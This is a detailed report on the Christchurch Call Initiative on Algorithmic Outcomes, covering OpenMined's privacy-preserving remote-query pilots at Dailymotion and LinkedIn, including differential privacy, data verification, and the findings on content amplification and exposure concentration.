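# The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes: OpenMined's pilots at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, 2022–2023

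## Why the Initiative was set up and what it promised

The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes ("the Initiative") is a project to let outside researchers study the software that chooses what people see on social media, without giving them the platforms' data. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced it in September 2022. They chose OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source privacy software, to build a tool for this. The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, a UK government case study in OpenMined's own words. By then, four outside researchers had sent queries to Dailymotion, a French video platform, and LinkedIn, a professional network that Microsoft owns.

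### The attack and the Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people and injured dozens more at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He livestreamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report later found that online content had helped radicalise him, and Newstalk ZB reported in *Christchurch Call marks two years* that he had cited YouTube as an influence.

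Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led the adoption of the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and online companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online ("extremist content"). Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter were among the first supporters, according to the French Embassy in Brunei's *The Christchurch Call to Action*. The Trump administration declined to join. The United States joined two years later under President Biden, according to NZEdge's *Biden Backs NZ's Stance Against Online Extremism*.

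In the Christchurch Call, the companies promised to review "algorithms and other processes that may drive users towards and/or amplify" extremist content, to look for points where they could intervene, and to make changes where they found a problem. Each company would review its own systems. Reporting on the review was optional, and any reporting had to avoid "compromising trade secrets". Governments and companies also jointly promised to support research and to develop interventions based on "trusted information sharing" about what algorithms do, but the text gave researchers no right to see a platform's data.

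Progress on these promises was slow. At their 2021 summit the members agreed to look for ways to understand "algorithmic outcomes", a phrase later used in the Initiative's name. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* records that several speakers at a summit complained of a lack of progress on the algorithm commitments and said that third parties had no way to audit the platforms. Governments also wanted evidence because, as Ardern told reporters, they could hardly regulate something "so poorly understood" (RNZ, *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms*, 2022).

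### Recommender systems, impressions and amplification

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. It records what a person clicks, likes, shares or ignores, builds a model of that person's tastes, and moves items that match those tastes up the feed. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, compare it to a personal newspaper editor. They wrote the paper for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, and had taken part in the talks that led to the Initiative.

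Knott and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in recommender systems. Users can respond only to what the system has already shown them, so it learns partly from its own earlier choices and may steer them into ever narrower kinds of content. Other research has found that people are somewhat more inclined to share posts that express moral outrage, attack a political out-group or contain falsehoods. Knott and colleagues argue that if a recommender system keeps learning from that inclination, it could lead some users towards extremist content.

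Studies from outside the companies have not settled whether this happens. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) sent simulated users through YouTube's recommendations and found that they could move from milder right-wing channels to more extreme ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) used YouTube's public data interface and found that recommendations led towards moderate channels instead. The concern is about a system that adapts to each person's past behaviour, but a simulated user has almost no viewing history, and the public interface reported only what YouTube would recommend to an anonymous visitor. Reading the code does not help much either. Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023, but the Knight First Amendment Institute explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the ranking comes from models trained on users' past engagement, and Twitter released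 neither the models nor the data.

A company's own records are much more informative. An impression is one recorded showing of an item to a user, and an impression log is a very long table of impressions, typically listing the item, the user, the time and what the user did next. A researcher can use the log to count how often each kind of content reached people.

Amplification is the extra exposure a recommender system gives an item, compared with a stated baseline. The best-known measurement comes from Twitter. When the company introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a control group on the old feed, which showed the newest tweets first. Huszár and colleagues later logged all the tweets each group saw during a period in 2020. The control group had over 11 million users, and the group with the personalised feed had over 46 million. If users of the personalised feed see 150 tweets from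 a party for every 100 that the control group sees, the amplification is 50 per cent. According to Knott and colleagues, Twitter's system amplified every category of political content in the study, in every country it covered.

A platform without a control group like Twitter's has to use some other baseline, and the amplification figure will depend on which one it chooses. Amplification also measures only exposure. It cannot show whether anyone's opinions changed, which is the harder question behind the word "radicalisation".

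### Why platforms keep outsiders away from the data

An impression log shows what individual people looked at, so releasing it would breach their privacy. It also reveals how a commercially valuable ranking system behaves. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* gave the example of a spam filter. Publishing the filter would teach spammers how to get around it, and testing it under working conditions would mean reading people's inboxes.

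According to Beers and Toner (2025) in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, companies that let researchers in usually require lengthy legal agreements, work inside a secure building, tight limits on the questions, or some combination of these. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) gave a similar account in its *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), which adds ethical and practical problems to the legal ones. Companies and researchers both carry these burdens, and must take them on again for each new company. Most independent research therefore covers a single platform and cannot follow users who move from one service to another.

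Twitter could safely publish only aggregate figures from its amplification study, so other researchers could not properly check the result, as the company acknowledged in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*. In that post, from January 2022, Twitter announced a partnership with OpenMined to test privacy-enhancing technologies, which let someone compute an answer from data while limiting what else they learn. Knott and colleagues had been asking Twitter for a study run inside the company using its existing methods, and Twitter suggested that they use OpenMined's software for it.

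The US government was interested in the same methods, with some caution. When the White House asked for public comment on them in June 2022, it warned in *Advancing a vision for privacy enhancing technologies* (2022) that they could create a "false veneer of privacy", leading people to think an arrangement is more private than it is.

### The announcement of September 2022

The partners presented the Initiative at the Christchurch Call's third Leaders' Summit, which MFAT's *Christchurch Call Leaders' Summit 2022, New York* places on 20 September 2022 (MFAT is New Zealand's foreign ministry). Hearn (2022), in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*, reposted the official text for the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand. The plan was for about nine months of work at a total cost of about US$1.5 million, with three milestones:

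1. Build the software.
2. Test it on synthetic data, meaning artificial records made to resemble real ones.
3. Have one or more "trusted partners" try it on real datasets, to show that results are reproducible and that the system functions.

The partners named four technologies that would let researchers work remotely within each platform's rules on data use. OpenMined was already combining such methods in its open-source software, PySyft.

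- Remote execution: the researcher's code runs on the platform's server, and only the result comes back.
- Federated learning: several sites train a shared model, each sending updates to the model while its records stay where they are.
- Differential privacy: a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result, usually met by adding random noise.
- Secure multi-party computation: several parties calculate a joint result, such as a total across two platforms, without showing one another their inputs.

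Federated learning and secure multi-party computation are mainly useful when the data are spread across more than one company. They fit the most ambitious part of the announcement, that researchers might eventually study "multiple platforms and types of platforms" together.

The table sets out what each partner was to do, with the amounts that the partners published.

| Partner | Role | Published amount |
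|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Help to establish the project and coordinate it with the other members of the Christchurch Call | NZ$917,000 |
| United States | With New Zealand, help to ensure that the work serves all members and that tests cover different types of service | None |
| Twitter | Provide the first proof of concept, through its machine-learning ethics team, by letting trusted partners replicate its amplification study | None |
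| Microsoft | Give financial support and explore a test on a second platform | $500,000 |
| OpenMined | Develop and test the software, and brief the members of the Christchurch Call | Not a funder |

### Who paid

A Cabinet committee agreed on 14 September 2022 to fund New Zealand's share with NZ$917,000 from the Prime Minister's Emerging Priorities Fund, and the full Cabinet confirmed the decision on 19 September, the day before the summit. The papers are in DPMC's *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022). Microsoft published its pledge of $500,000 on the day of the summit in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022).

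Accounts differ on whether the United States government and Twitter also funded the project. Ardern asked her colleagues to approve a project "jointly funded with the United States government, Twitter and Microsoft". Reuters, in *NZ's Ardern says Christchurch Call anti-online hate project gets new tech investments* (2022), reported that New Zealand and the three partners would all invest, in an undisclosed sum. But RNZ, in *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022), named only New Zealand and Microsoft as funders and reported that Twitter would support the development. RNZ also noted that Facebook and Google were missing.

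The official text mostly supports RNZ. It opens by announcing "investment" from all four partners, but it lists money only from New Zealand and Microsoft. Twitter's entry lists staff work and access to its data, and the American entry is simply "support". "Jointly funded" was most likely a loose description that included contributions other than cash.

The published sums, however, fall short of the budget. At the exchange rate then, about 59 US cents to the New Zealand dollar, NZ$917,000 was worth about US$540,000. With Microsoft's pledge, assuming it was in US dollars, the total comes to a little over US$1 million, which leaves more than US$450,000 of the planned cost without a named funder. Twitter had written of its "investment" in privacy-enhancing technologies that January, so it may have paid for part of the work, or the budget may have included the value of staff time. Neither Twitter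 nor the US government published a figure that would explain the gap.

### A long-term question and a first test

The Initiative had a long-term aim and a much narrower immediate one, and the publicity tended to conflate them. In the long term, the members of the Christchurch Call wanted to know how extremist content spreads across platforms and what part online activity plays in radicalisation. Ardern's proposal to Cabinet started from those questions, but Cabinet agreed to support "a software tool that could help overcome regulatory and commercial obstacles to independent research".

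The first phase tested that tool, and Microsoft called it a pilot project to serve as a "proof of function". None of the three milestones mentions extremist content, and the Twitter study chosen for replication was about politicians' tweets and links to news outlets. The partners could therefore meet all three milestones without learning anything about whether recommender systems spread extremist content. OpenMined's project summary for the 2025 AI Action Summit, *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025), describes understanding the role of algorithms in radicalisation as the aim of the whole Initiative, and a working transparency system as the achievement of its first phase.

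In the 2022 text that Hearn reposted, the partners acknowledged that the Initiative "won't tell us all we need to know", but said it would give researchers better access to the data they needed to answer such questions. If the pilot succeeded, later phases could bring in other platforms for more testing and work towards a version ready for routine use by a wide range of independent researchers.

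## How researchers queried the data without seeing it

Dailymotion and LinkedIn kept their impression logs on their own servers, and the researchers sent code to the logs instead of receiving copies. Three of the four researchers worked from the United States and one from the United Kingdom, according to *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025). Most of that paper's authors work at OpenMined, and all four people who wrote the Initiative's technical report also co-wrote the paper.

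### One query from start to finish

For example, the researchers used one Dailymotion query to find out whether the platform's algorithms gave extra exposure to videos with a high "suggestiveness score", an internal measure of sexual and violent content. Beers and Toner outline the query, which used the simplest of OpenMined's set-ups. The technical detail comes from OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a June 2023 tutorial for the same kind of set-up.

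The platform first starts a PySyft server on its own infrastructure, for example in its existing cloud account. Nobody outside the company learns anything at this stage. The main danger is poor security, since the server will hold sensitive data and accept outside connections. The tutorial's server starts with a default administrator password, which the owner has to change before real use. According to the UK government's case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

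The platform then loads two versions of the dataset, one real and one mock. At Dailymotion, the real version linked each video's ID, title and tags to how heavily the algorithm recommended it. The mock version has the same columns and types of value, but the values are fake. The platform decides what to load, so a researcher could not directly notice a missing column or a deleted row. Mock data can leak information if the platform makes them carelessly. Wagh and colleagues allow for mock data that include a few real records, which the researcher could then read.

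Next, the researcher gets an account with access to the mock data and a description of the dataset, but not to the real records. The platform learns who the researcher is and can turn people away.

The researcher writes an analysis in Python and tests it on the mock data. PySyft packages the code as a function tied to a named dataset, so that approval for one dataset does not extend to another. The researcher submits the function with a stated purpose, which in the Dailymotion case was an explanation of exactly how the code would answer the question about suggestive videos. The platform therefore learns what the researcher is looking for and how, which could matter if the study might embarrass the company. The code may also fail on the real data, because it has run only on mock data.

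The platform's staff review the request. They can read the code, run it on the mock data, ask for changes or refuse. A reviewer should catch code that would return individual records or reveal a trade secret, but may miss a subtler leak or reject a harmless question that the company would rather not answer.

If the platform approves, the code runs on the real data. In the tutorial, a member of the company's staff runs it, looks at the result and then puts it on the server for the researcher to collect. The company sees the result first and could withhold or replace it. OpenMined raises this problem in the tutorial, asking how auditors can know that their results "haven't been faked".

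Only the result, such as a table of averages, leaves the server. The researcher learns that result and anything they can infer from it.

### Other ways to give access

OpenMined designed this process to avoid the drawbacks of older methods, which the table compares with it.

| Form of access | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The company hands over or publishes a copy of its data or model | The company loses control of the copy, which may also drift out of step with the live system |
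| On-site access | The researcher works on a secure computer in a controlled building | Few people can get there, and the company's rules and computing resources limit the work |
| Fixed query interface | The company builds a service that answers certain kinds of question | Every new kind of question needs new software |
| Data clean room | The company opens the data for a set period, then deletes the data and the code | Other researchers cannot easily repeat the study |
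| Remote code through PySyft | The researcher writes any analysis and asks the company to run it | The company has to review each request and can refuse it |

On-site access is similar to PySyft. The US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers admit researchers who have obtained "special sworn status". They leave their electronics outside, write their analysis at a secure computer and go home without the results. An employee reviews the code, runs it and sends them the output. PySyft keeps the review, but researchers don't have to travel, and they can use the mock data to develop their code on their own machines.

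A fixed interface is still the better choice when many people want to ask similar questions, because the company can approve that type of question once and then answer it for everyone with little extra work. PySyft is better suited to varied questions, but somebody has to check each new piece of code unless the company can automate approval.

The pilots may also have benefited researchers legally. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, the older methods left researchers with significant legal liability, which the pilots removed because the researchers never saw the underlying data.

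### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

Keeping the records on the server does not by itself protect the people in them. Suppose a researcher asks how many users watched a video, then how many users other than one particular person watched it. Each total is harmless on its own, but the difference between them shows whether that person watched the video. A reviewer who looks at one request at a time could easily approve both.

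Differential privacy deals with this by making the answer partly random. Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one person's data removed or changed. M is the randomised calculation, and S is any set of answers that it might give. M satisfies differential privacy at level ε (the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

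The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.11, so anyone who sees the answer learns very little about whether a given person is in the data. A larger ε allows a more accurate answer but gives weaker protection.

The Laplace mechanism is a common way to meet this condition. The researcher works out the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the true answer. The code then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. Removing one person shifts the centre of the distribution of possible answers by no more than the sensitivity. At this scale, that shift changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at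 most e^ε.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher counts the users who saw a certain kind of post. Each user can add at most 1 to the count, so the sensitivity is 1, and at ε = 0.1 the scale of the noise is 10. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, or about 14. That is only 0.14% of a count of 10,000, but it is 71% of a count of 20, which makes the answer nearly useless. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* advises against the method for small datasets and small subsets for this reason. This could seriously limit research into extremist content if only a few users in the data saw any.

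Privacy losses add up across queries. If the data owner sets a total budget of 1, the researcher can run ten queries at ε = 0.1. Repeated queries must count too, because averaging ten noisy answers to the same question would cut the standard deviation from 14 to about 4.5. The researcher could also use the whole budget on a single count, which would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4, or 7% of the count of 20, but leave no budget for other queries. If four researchers each had a budget of 1 and pooled their results, the total loss could reach 4.

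The sensitivity also depends on how often each person can appear. If the researcher counts rows and one user may contribute 30 of them, the noise grows thirtyfold, to a standard deviation of about 424. That is about 4% of a count of 10,000 but more than twenty times a count of 20. A frequent visitor could account for many rows in LinkedIn's log, because each row represented the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session, according to OpenDP, the project behind the privacy library that LinkedIn chose.

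A data owner can limit the noise by capping the number of rows per user, but this discards some data. It can also offer a weaker privacy guarantee. The blog *Ted is writing things* gives the example of Facebook's maps of people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had an overall ε of 2 for each user on each day. That guarantee covers only one day of a person's data, so the total privacy loss over several months could be far higher.

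### How the two platforms differed

LinkedIn required differential privacy. The researchers had to write their queries with OpenDP's library, and LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets. Wagh and colleagues write that the system enforced the budget automatically "for each request". They do not say whether LinkedIn also capped the total across requests, which would be needed to limit the combined privacy loss.

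It is also unclear how the automatic enforcement worked. OpenMined explains in its guide to differential privacy that PySyft has no such feature built in. Researchers add the noise in their own code, and both sides have to keep track of the privacy budget. LinkedIn's server may have had an extra check for the pilot.

Accounts differ on whether Dailymotion used differential privacy. According to OpenMined's case study for the UK government, queries at both platforms had differential privacy guarantees, and PySyft enforced the privacy budgets. But Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose to have its data governance team manually approve each query, "unlike LinkedIn's differential privacy requirements".

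Wagh and colleagues are more likely to be right, because their account is more specific and the people who wrote the technical report helped write it. The UK government's page also lists differential privacy on all results as a design requirement, and OpenMined may have described that requirement as if it had been met for every result. However, Wagh and colleagues say that a measure of inequality the researchers calculated at Dailymotion was differentially private. The researchers could have added noise without the company requiring it. Dailymotion therefore seems to have relied on human review, with differential privacy in at least one analysis but probably not all.

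When a Dailymotion query had no added noise, the researchers got exact figures, but users' privacy depended on a reviewer spotting every leak, including leaks from combinations of queries. LinkedIn's users had a mathematical guarantee of privacy, whose strength depended on ε.

OpenDP, Wagh and colleagues, and the UK government's page all omit the value of ε. Without it, a reader cannot judge how strong the privacy protection was or how much noise the published figures contain. Such gaps are common. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their settings and that ε varies more widely in industry than in academic research.

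The mock data caused problems at LinkedIn as well. Wagh and colleagues report that the study would have been impossible without it, but that it was sometimes misleading. It was smaller than the real dataset and followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unexpected problems on the server, and the researchers had to learn about the real data through repeated requests.

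Differential privacy makes a mismatch like this a bigger problem. To calculate a noisy average, a researcher usually has to cap each person's contribution beforehand. A cap that suits a bell curve may cut down the contributions of the most active users in the real data, while a much higher cap adds more noise. Every failed attempt that returns a noisy answer also uses up some of the privacy budget.

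### How the form of access affects accuracy

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how far different kinds of data could mislead an auditor. They trained one model to predict reoffending among about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage among about 222,000 people in New York. A simulated auditor then measured how differently each model treated two racial groups.

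The researchers first ran each audit with complete data to find the range that probably contained the true difference (a 95% confidence interval). They then gave the auditor worse data and counted how many of the new estimates fell within that range. The figures in the table span both models, in versions with low and high racial disparity.

| What the auditor received | Share of estimates within the original range |
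|---|---|
| Noisy totals from the full sample, ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Noisy totals from the full sample, ε = 0.05 | 63–99% |
| Noisy totals from 1,000 records, ε = 0.5 | 8–63% |
| Individual records and model outputs, with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% |
| Synthetic records | 8% or less |

Differential privacy did little harm to the estimates when the sample was large. The poor figures for 1,000 records are partly due to the small sample. When the auditor had individual records without noise for only 3% of the insurance sample (about 2,000 people), just 20–23% of estimates fell within the range. Zaccour and colleagues also point out that an imprecise estimate can still lead to the right conclusion. They found that at ε = 0.5 or above, even the noisy totals from 1,000 records were very unlikely to mislead an auditor about which group was worse off.

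Synthetic records were much worse. They made disparities look smaller than they were, and one of the four generators always produced data in which the groups appeared equal. This supports PySyft's approach, in which researchers write code using mock data but get their results from the real data. It also means that outsiders could not reliably audit a platform using only a synthetic log.

Incomplete data could also mislead an auditor. When records lacked some of the model's inputs, the audit results for the insurance model became unreliable after the loss of only two or three minor inputs, while the parole model could lose five to seven before this happened. An auditor who does not know the full list of inputs cannot tell that any are missing, and will typically underestimate the disparity.

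Zaccour and colleagues cite the Initiative as an example of what researchers can learn from noisy totals if the company cooperates and lets them vary their queries. They want companies to tell auditors the sample size and the privacy budget. They think totals alone are not enough, because auditors also need detailed records to find out why a disparity exists. In their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), they recommend combining public statistics, remote analysis tools and secure access to real records.

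Their results apply only loosely to the pilots. They tested yes-or-no predictions, where each person adds one record to a table of counts. An impression log can hold many rows for one person, and some people are far more active than others, so it may need considerably more noise. But LinkedIn's log had about 70 million rows, so broad totals should stay accurate despite a reasonable amount of noise.

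### Trust in the company's logs

The researchers had no independent way to confirm that they were querying the right data. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest set-up requires the auditor to trust that the company has not faked, swapped or tampered with the assets. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset but does not test whether the dataset is genuine, so a company could remove embarrassing records and still follow every privacy rule.

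OpenMined planned five set-ups and proposed more verification in the later ones. It expected that faking or swapping the data would be very difficult in the fifth. Its proposals include secure enclaves, computer chips that can prove to outsiders which software they are running. OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, later tested an enclave with a public model and a public dataset. Beers and Toner report that the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides approved.

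An enclave could stop a platform from secretly changing a researcher's code or the answer, but it would not show that the platform had loaded a complete log. OpenMined also mentions signed hashes, digital fingerprints that change if the data change. If a platform gave an outside body a fingerprint of each day's log when the log was made, it could not later delete records without someone noticing, but it could still leave records out from the start. Beers and Toner say future set-ups could include protection against deleted logs and swapped models, so the pilots did not have it.

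OpenMined was also developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. This would stop companies from seeing exactly what a critic was investigating, but it would make the kind of manual review Dailymotion used much harder. Companies would need to rely more on automatic limits such as a privacy budget.

None of these tools forces a company to accept a question. In every OpenMined deployment up to the time Beers and Toner wrote, the owner could approve or deny each request. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop for important research that a company would rather decline.

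## What the researchers found at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

Dailymotion and LinkedIn approved questions about suggestive videos, industries and how evenly each platform spread exposure. The Christchurch Call published the answers in 2024 in a technical report, *AI Transparency in Practice*, by Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia. Wagh and colleagues repeated the main figures a year later. OpenMined, OpenDP, and Beers and Toner published shorter summaries of parts of the work, and the summaries do not always agree.

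### The datasets and the researchers

Dailymotion supplied about 10 million records of video recommendations. According to Wagh and colleagues, the researchers used each video's suggestiveness score, its view count and a label showing which of three algorithms had handled it.

LinkedIn's 70 million rows described public posts. The log recorded only the top post in each session, so it would omit any post that never ranked first. The researchers used the industry category (one of 18), education level and exposure to job advertisements.

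Platform logs avoid a common weakness of outside audits because they include people who would never volunteer. Some auditors ask volunteers to install a browser plug-in that records what a platform shows them. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*, Clément Henin, who wrote his doctorate on explaining algorithms, warned that only people already keen on auditing will install one. But Wagh and colleagues do not say what period the two datasets covered or how the companies selected the records.

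Four external researchers worked on both datasets. According to the UK government's case study, the first produced descriptive statistics (such as counts, averages and ranges) for each platform, and the others built their projects on these. An analyst with a copy of the data can get such statistics in minutes, but these researchers could see only mock data and needed the statistics before they could write sensible queries. The case study does not say how the other three divided the later work.

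The four researchers were external to the platforms, but it is unclear how independent they were of OpenMined, whose software the pilots were testing. The technical report also has four authors, all of whom Wagh and colleagues list under OpenMined in 2025. They also use "we" when they describe running the LinkedIn queries, which suggests that at least some of the authors were among the researchers.

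### Suggestive videos on Dailymotion

Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content".

Wagh and colleagues report that the three algorithms behaved differently. Algorithm A, the main recommender, handled 77% of traffic and recommended videos with every level of suggestiveness, while Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think Dailymotion probably separated the content on purpose, either to reassure advertisers or to comply with regulations.

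The cut-off at 0.5 is unlikely to be an accident. If the 10 million records were split like the traffic, about 2.3 million came from B and C, and some highly suggestive videos should have appeared among them by chance unless such videos were extremely rare. The cause of the cut-off cannot be determined from the log. The algorithms may have learned to avoid suggestive videos, or Dailymotion may have removed them from the list before the algorithms ranked it.

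B and C recommended no highly suggestive videos, so they cannot have amplified them. The overall finding therefore depends on Algorithm A, and whether A amplified these videos depends on the baseline. For example, if they made up 5% of A's recommendations and 5% of the catalogue, A did not amplify them relative to the catalogue. But if they made up only 2% of the videos that users searched for, their share of A's recommendations was two and a half times their share of searches. Neither Beers and Toner nor Wagh and colleagues state the baseline or the size of the effect.

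Wagh and colleagues plot each video's score against its view count. The plot can show whether suggestive videos had more views than tame ones, but a video's title, thumbnail and existing audience also affect its views.

Dailymotion calculated the score, so a violent video that the company wrongly scored as mild would count as mild in the audit. The score also combines sexual and violent content in one number, so if Algorithm A promoted violent videos and held back sexual ones, the two effects could cancel out. And a high score does not mean that a video is extremist.

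### Industries on LinkedIn

OpenMined writes that the researchers in the LinkedIn study examined how the algorithms distribute "job postings" across industries, but OpenDP writes that the data were about public posts.

OpenDP is right about the dataset. The published industry figures are also about posts, as Wagh and colleagues label their chart as the percentage of LinkedIn posts in each industry category. The confusion probably arose because the researchers also asked how the choice of algorithm affected which job advertisements people saw, and OpenMined seems to have merged the two questions. Wagh and colleagues report no separate results for job advertisements or education level.

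The researchers compared each industry's share of posts with its share of US employment, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Technology, finance and law had shares of posts two to three times their shares of employment. Wagh and colleagues are less consistent about which industries were underrepresented, listing manual work in their text but services and government in the caption to their chart.

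Privacy noise is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, because the average industry had nearly 4 million rows. The harder problem is working out how much the algorithm contributed. An industry's over-representation is the product of three ratios:

1. Its share of LinkedIn's members, divided by its share of employment.
2. Its share of the posts that members write, divided by its share of members.
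3. Its share of top-ranked posts, divided by its share of posts written.

Only the third ratio measures what the recommender system does. Suppose technology has 5% of jobs, 10% of LinkedIn's members, 12% of the posts they write and 12% of the top places in feeds. The ratios are then 2 (members to jobs), 1.2 (posts to members) and 1 (top places to posts). Technology is over-represented by a factor of 2.4, even though the algorithm hasn't favoured it. If technology had 20% of the posts and still 12% of the top places, it would be over-represented by the same factor, even though the algorithm was putting its posts at a disadvantage.

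Wagh and colleagues call the result a "demographic skew in platform participation", which fits the evidence well. They also present it as proof that their method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", which goes too far. A platform for professional networking would attract more lawyers than labourers under any ranking system. The baseline is also American, while LinkedIn has members worldwide, and they do not say whether the log was limited to users in the United States. They also do not say whether a post's industry was its author's or its viewer's.

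### How evenly each platform spread exposure

The researchers also measured how far recommendations were concentrated on a few items. One measure was the share that went to the top 10% of items. The other was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If there are n items, item i receives xᵢ recommendations, and the average is x̄, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

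The formula averages the difference in number of recommendations between every pair of items. It gives 0 if every item receives the same number of recommendations, and close to 1 if one item out of many receives them all.

The table gives the results from Wagh and colleagues. The last two columns apply the shares to an imaginary set of 10,000 recommendations spread over 1,000 items.

| Recommender | Gini coefficient | Share of top 10% | Average for each of the top 100 | Average for each of the other 900 |
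|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, Algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% | 75 | 2.8 |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% | 48 | 5.8 |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% | 25 | 8.3 |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% | 23 | 8.6 |

A video in Algorithm A's top 10% therefore received about 27 times as many recommendations as the average video outside it. OpenMined gives the 75% figure for Dailymotion as a whole, but in the table it applies only to Algorithm A. Algorithm B was much less concentrated, and Wagh and colleagues give no figure for Algorithm C.

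Algorithm A's two figures are barely consistent with each other. In the imaginary example, if the top 100 videos get exactly 75 recommendations each and the other 900 share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.65. Any inequality within either group raises it, and popularity online is usually very uneven even among hits. If the top 10% of videos get 75% of recommendations, two standard models of popularity, the Pareto and lognormal distributions, give coefficients of about 0.78 and 0.83. The researchers used differential privacy to calculate the coefficient, and if they capped the counts of the most popular videos to limit the noise, the cap would have lowered the result. The two figures may also come from slightly different sets of videos.

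Both measures also depend on which items the researchers counted. A log of recommendations leaves out videos that the algorithm never recommended. If Dailymotion had as many of these videos as there were in the log, counting them would raise a coefficient from 0.68 to 0.84.

OpenMined concluded that LinkedIn's algorithm distributes content more evenly than Dailymotion's. The data support this, but much of the difference could come from the type of content on each platform. A Dailymotion video can stay in the catalogue for years and be recommended to anyone, whereas a LinkedIn post usually interests its author's contacts for a few days. Most posts would reach few people even if the algorithm treated them all alike. If most posts in the log topped only one or two feeds, their counts could not differ by much.

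LinkedIn's figures also cover only the first post in each feed, which could bias them in either direction. The full feed is more even than the first posts alone if widely shared posts usually take first place, and less even if LinkedIn puts posts from close colleagues first and viral posts further down.

### What the logs cannot show about cause

None of these results isolates the effect of a recommender system. People may watch Dailymotion's top videos because the algorithm recommends them, or the algorithm may recommend them because people were already watching. Both can be true of the same video, since early views can lead to recommendations that bring more views. A researcher could compare recommended views with views from searches, but earlier recommendations may have influenced what people searched for.

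To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what similar users would have seen under a different system. Twitter's amplification study got this information from its control group. Knott and colleagues reviewed the methods for studying how recommender systems affect users and concluded that the best were those companies use internally. Companies routinely assign users at random to two versions of a system and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups' tastes alike on average, so a large difference between the groups must come from the system.

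The pilots compared algorithms, but Wagh and colleagues do not say how each platform decided which algorithm a user got. If Dailymotion used Algorithm A on its home page and Algorithm B beside news videos, for example, the gap between 75% and 48% could reflect the two settings and their audiences. Outsiders have to rely on a company to tell them how it assigns its algorithms. Carolina Are of Northumbria University, who told AlgorithmWatch that "a lot of auditing is conjecture", said that no third-party audit can succeed without transparency and communication from the platforms.

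The comparison between LinkedIn's two rankers was the closest to a controlled one. If LinkedIn assigned them at random, the results suggest that the AI ranker made exposure only slightly less even, with a Gini coefficient of 0.31 against 0.28. The difference is uncertain because Wagh and colleagues do not explain their margins of 0.02. It could easily be due to chance if the margins are standard errors, but it is just large enough to be probably real if they are 95% confidence margins.

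Concentration is also a poor guide to whether recommendations trap people in narrow kinds of content. Dailymotion says in a later statement about its recommendation tools that its algorithm encourages exploration and does not trap users in "repetitive loops or filter bubbles". The 75% figure neither supports nor contradicts this. If a platform showed everyone the same 100 videos on 100 different subjects, its recommendations would be highly concentrated, but each user would see great variety. Exposure would be spread evenly if each user instead got a separate set of ten nearly identical videos, even though everyone would see only a narrow kind of content.

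A researcher would have to follow each user's recommendations over time to tell these cases apart, and would also need a comparison group to find out whether the algorithm was responsible. PySyft could run such a study, but the platform would have to load logs that link each user's sessions and cover both groups, and tell the researchers how it had assigned users to each group.

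## Twitter's change of owner and the other obstacles

The partners had planned to start with Twitter, which already had a comparison group. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, META (unrelated to Facebook's parent company), had worked with OpenMined since January 2022. In the September announcement, Twitter promised to let trusted partners replicate Huszár and colleagues' study of political amplification.

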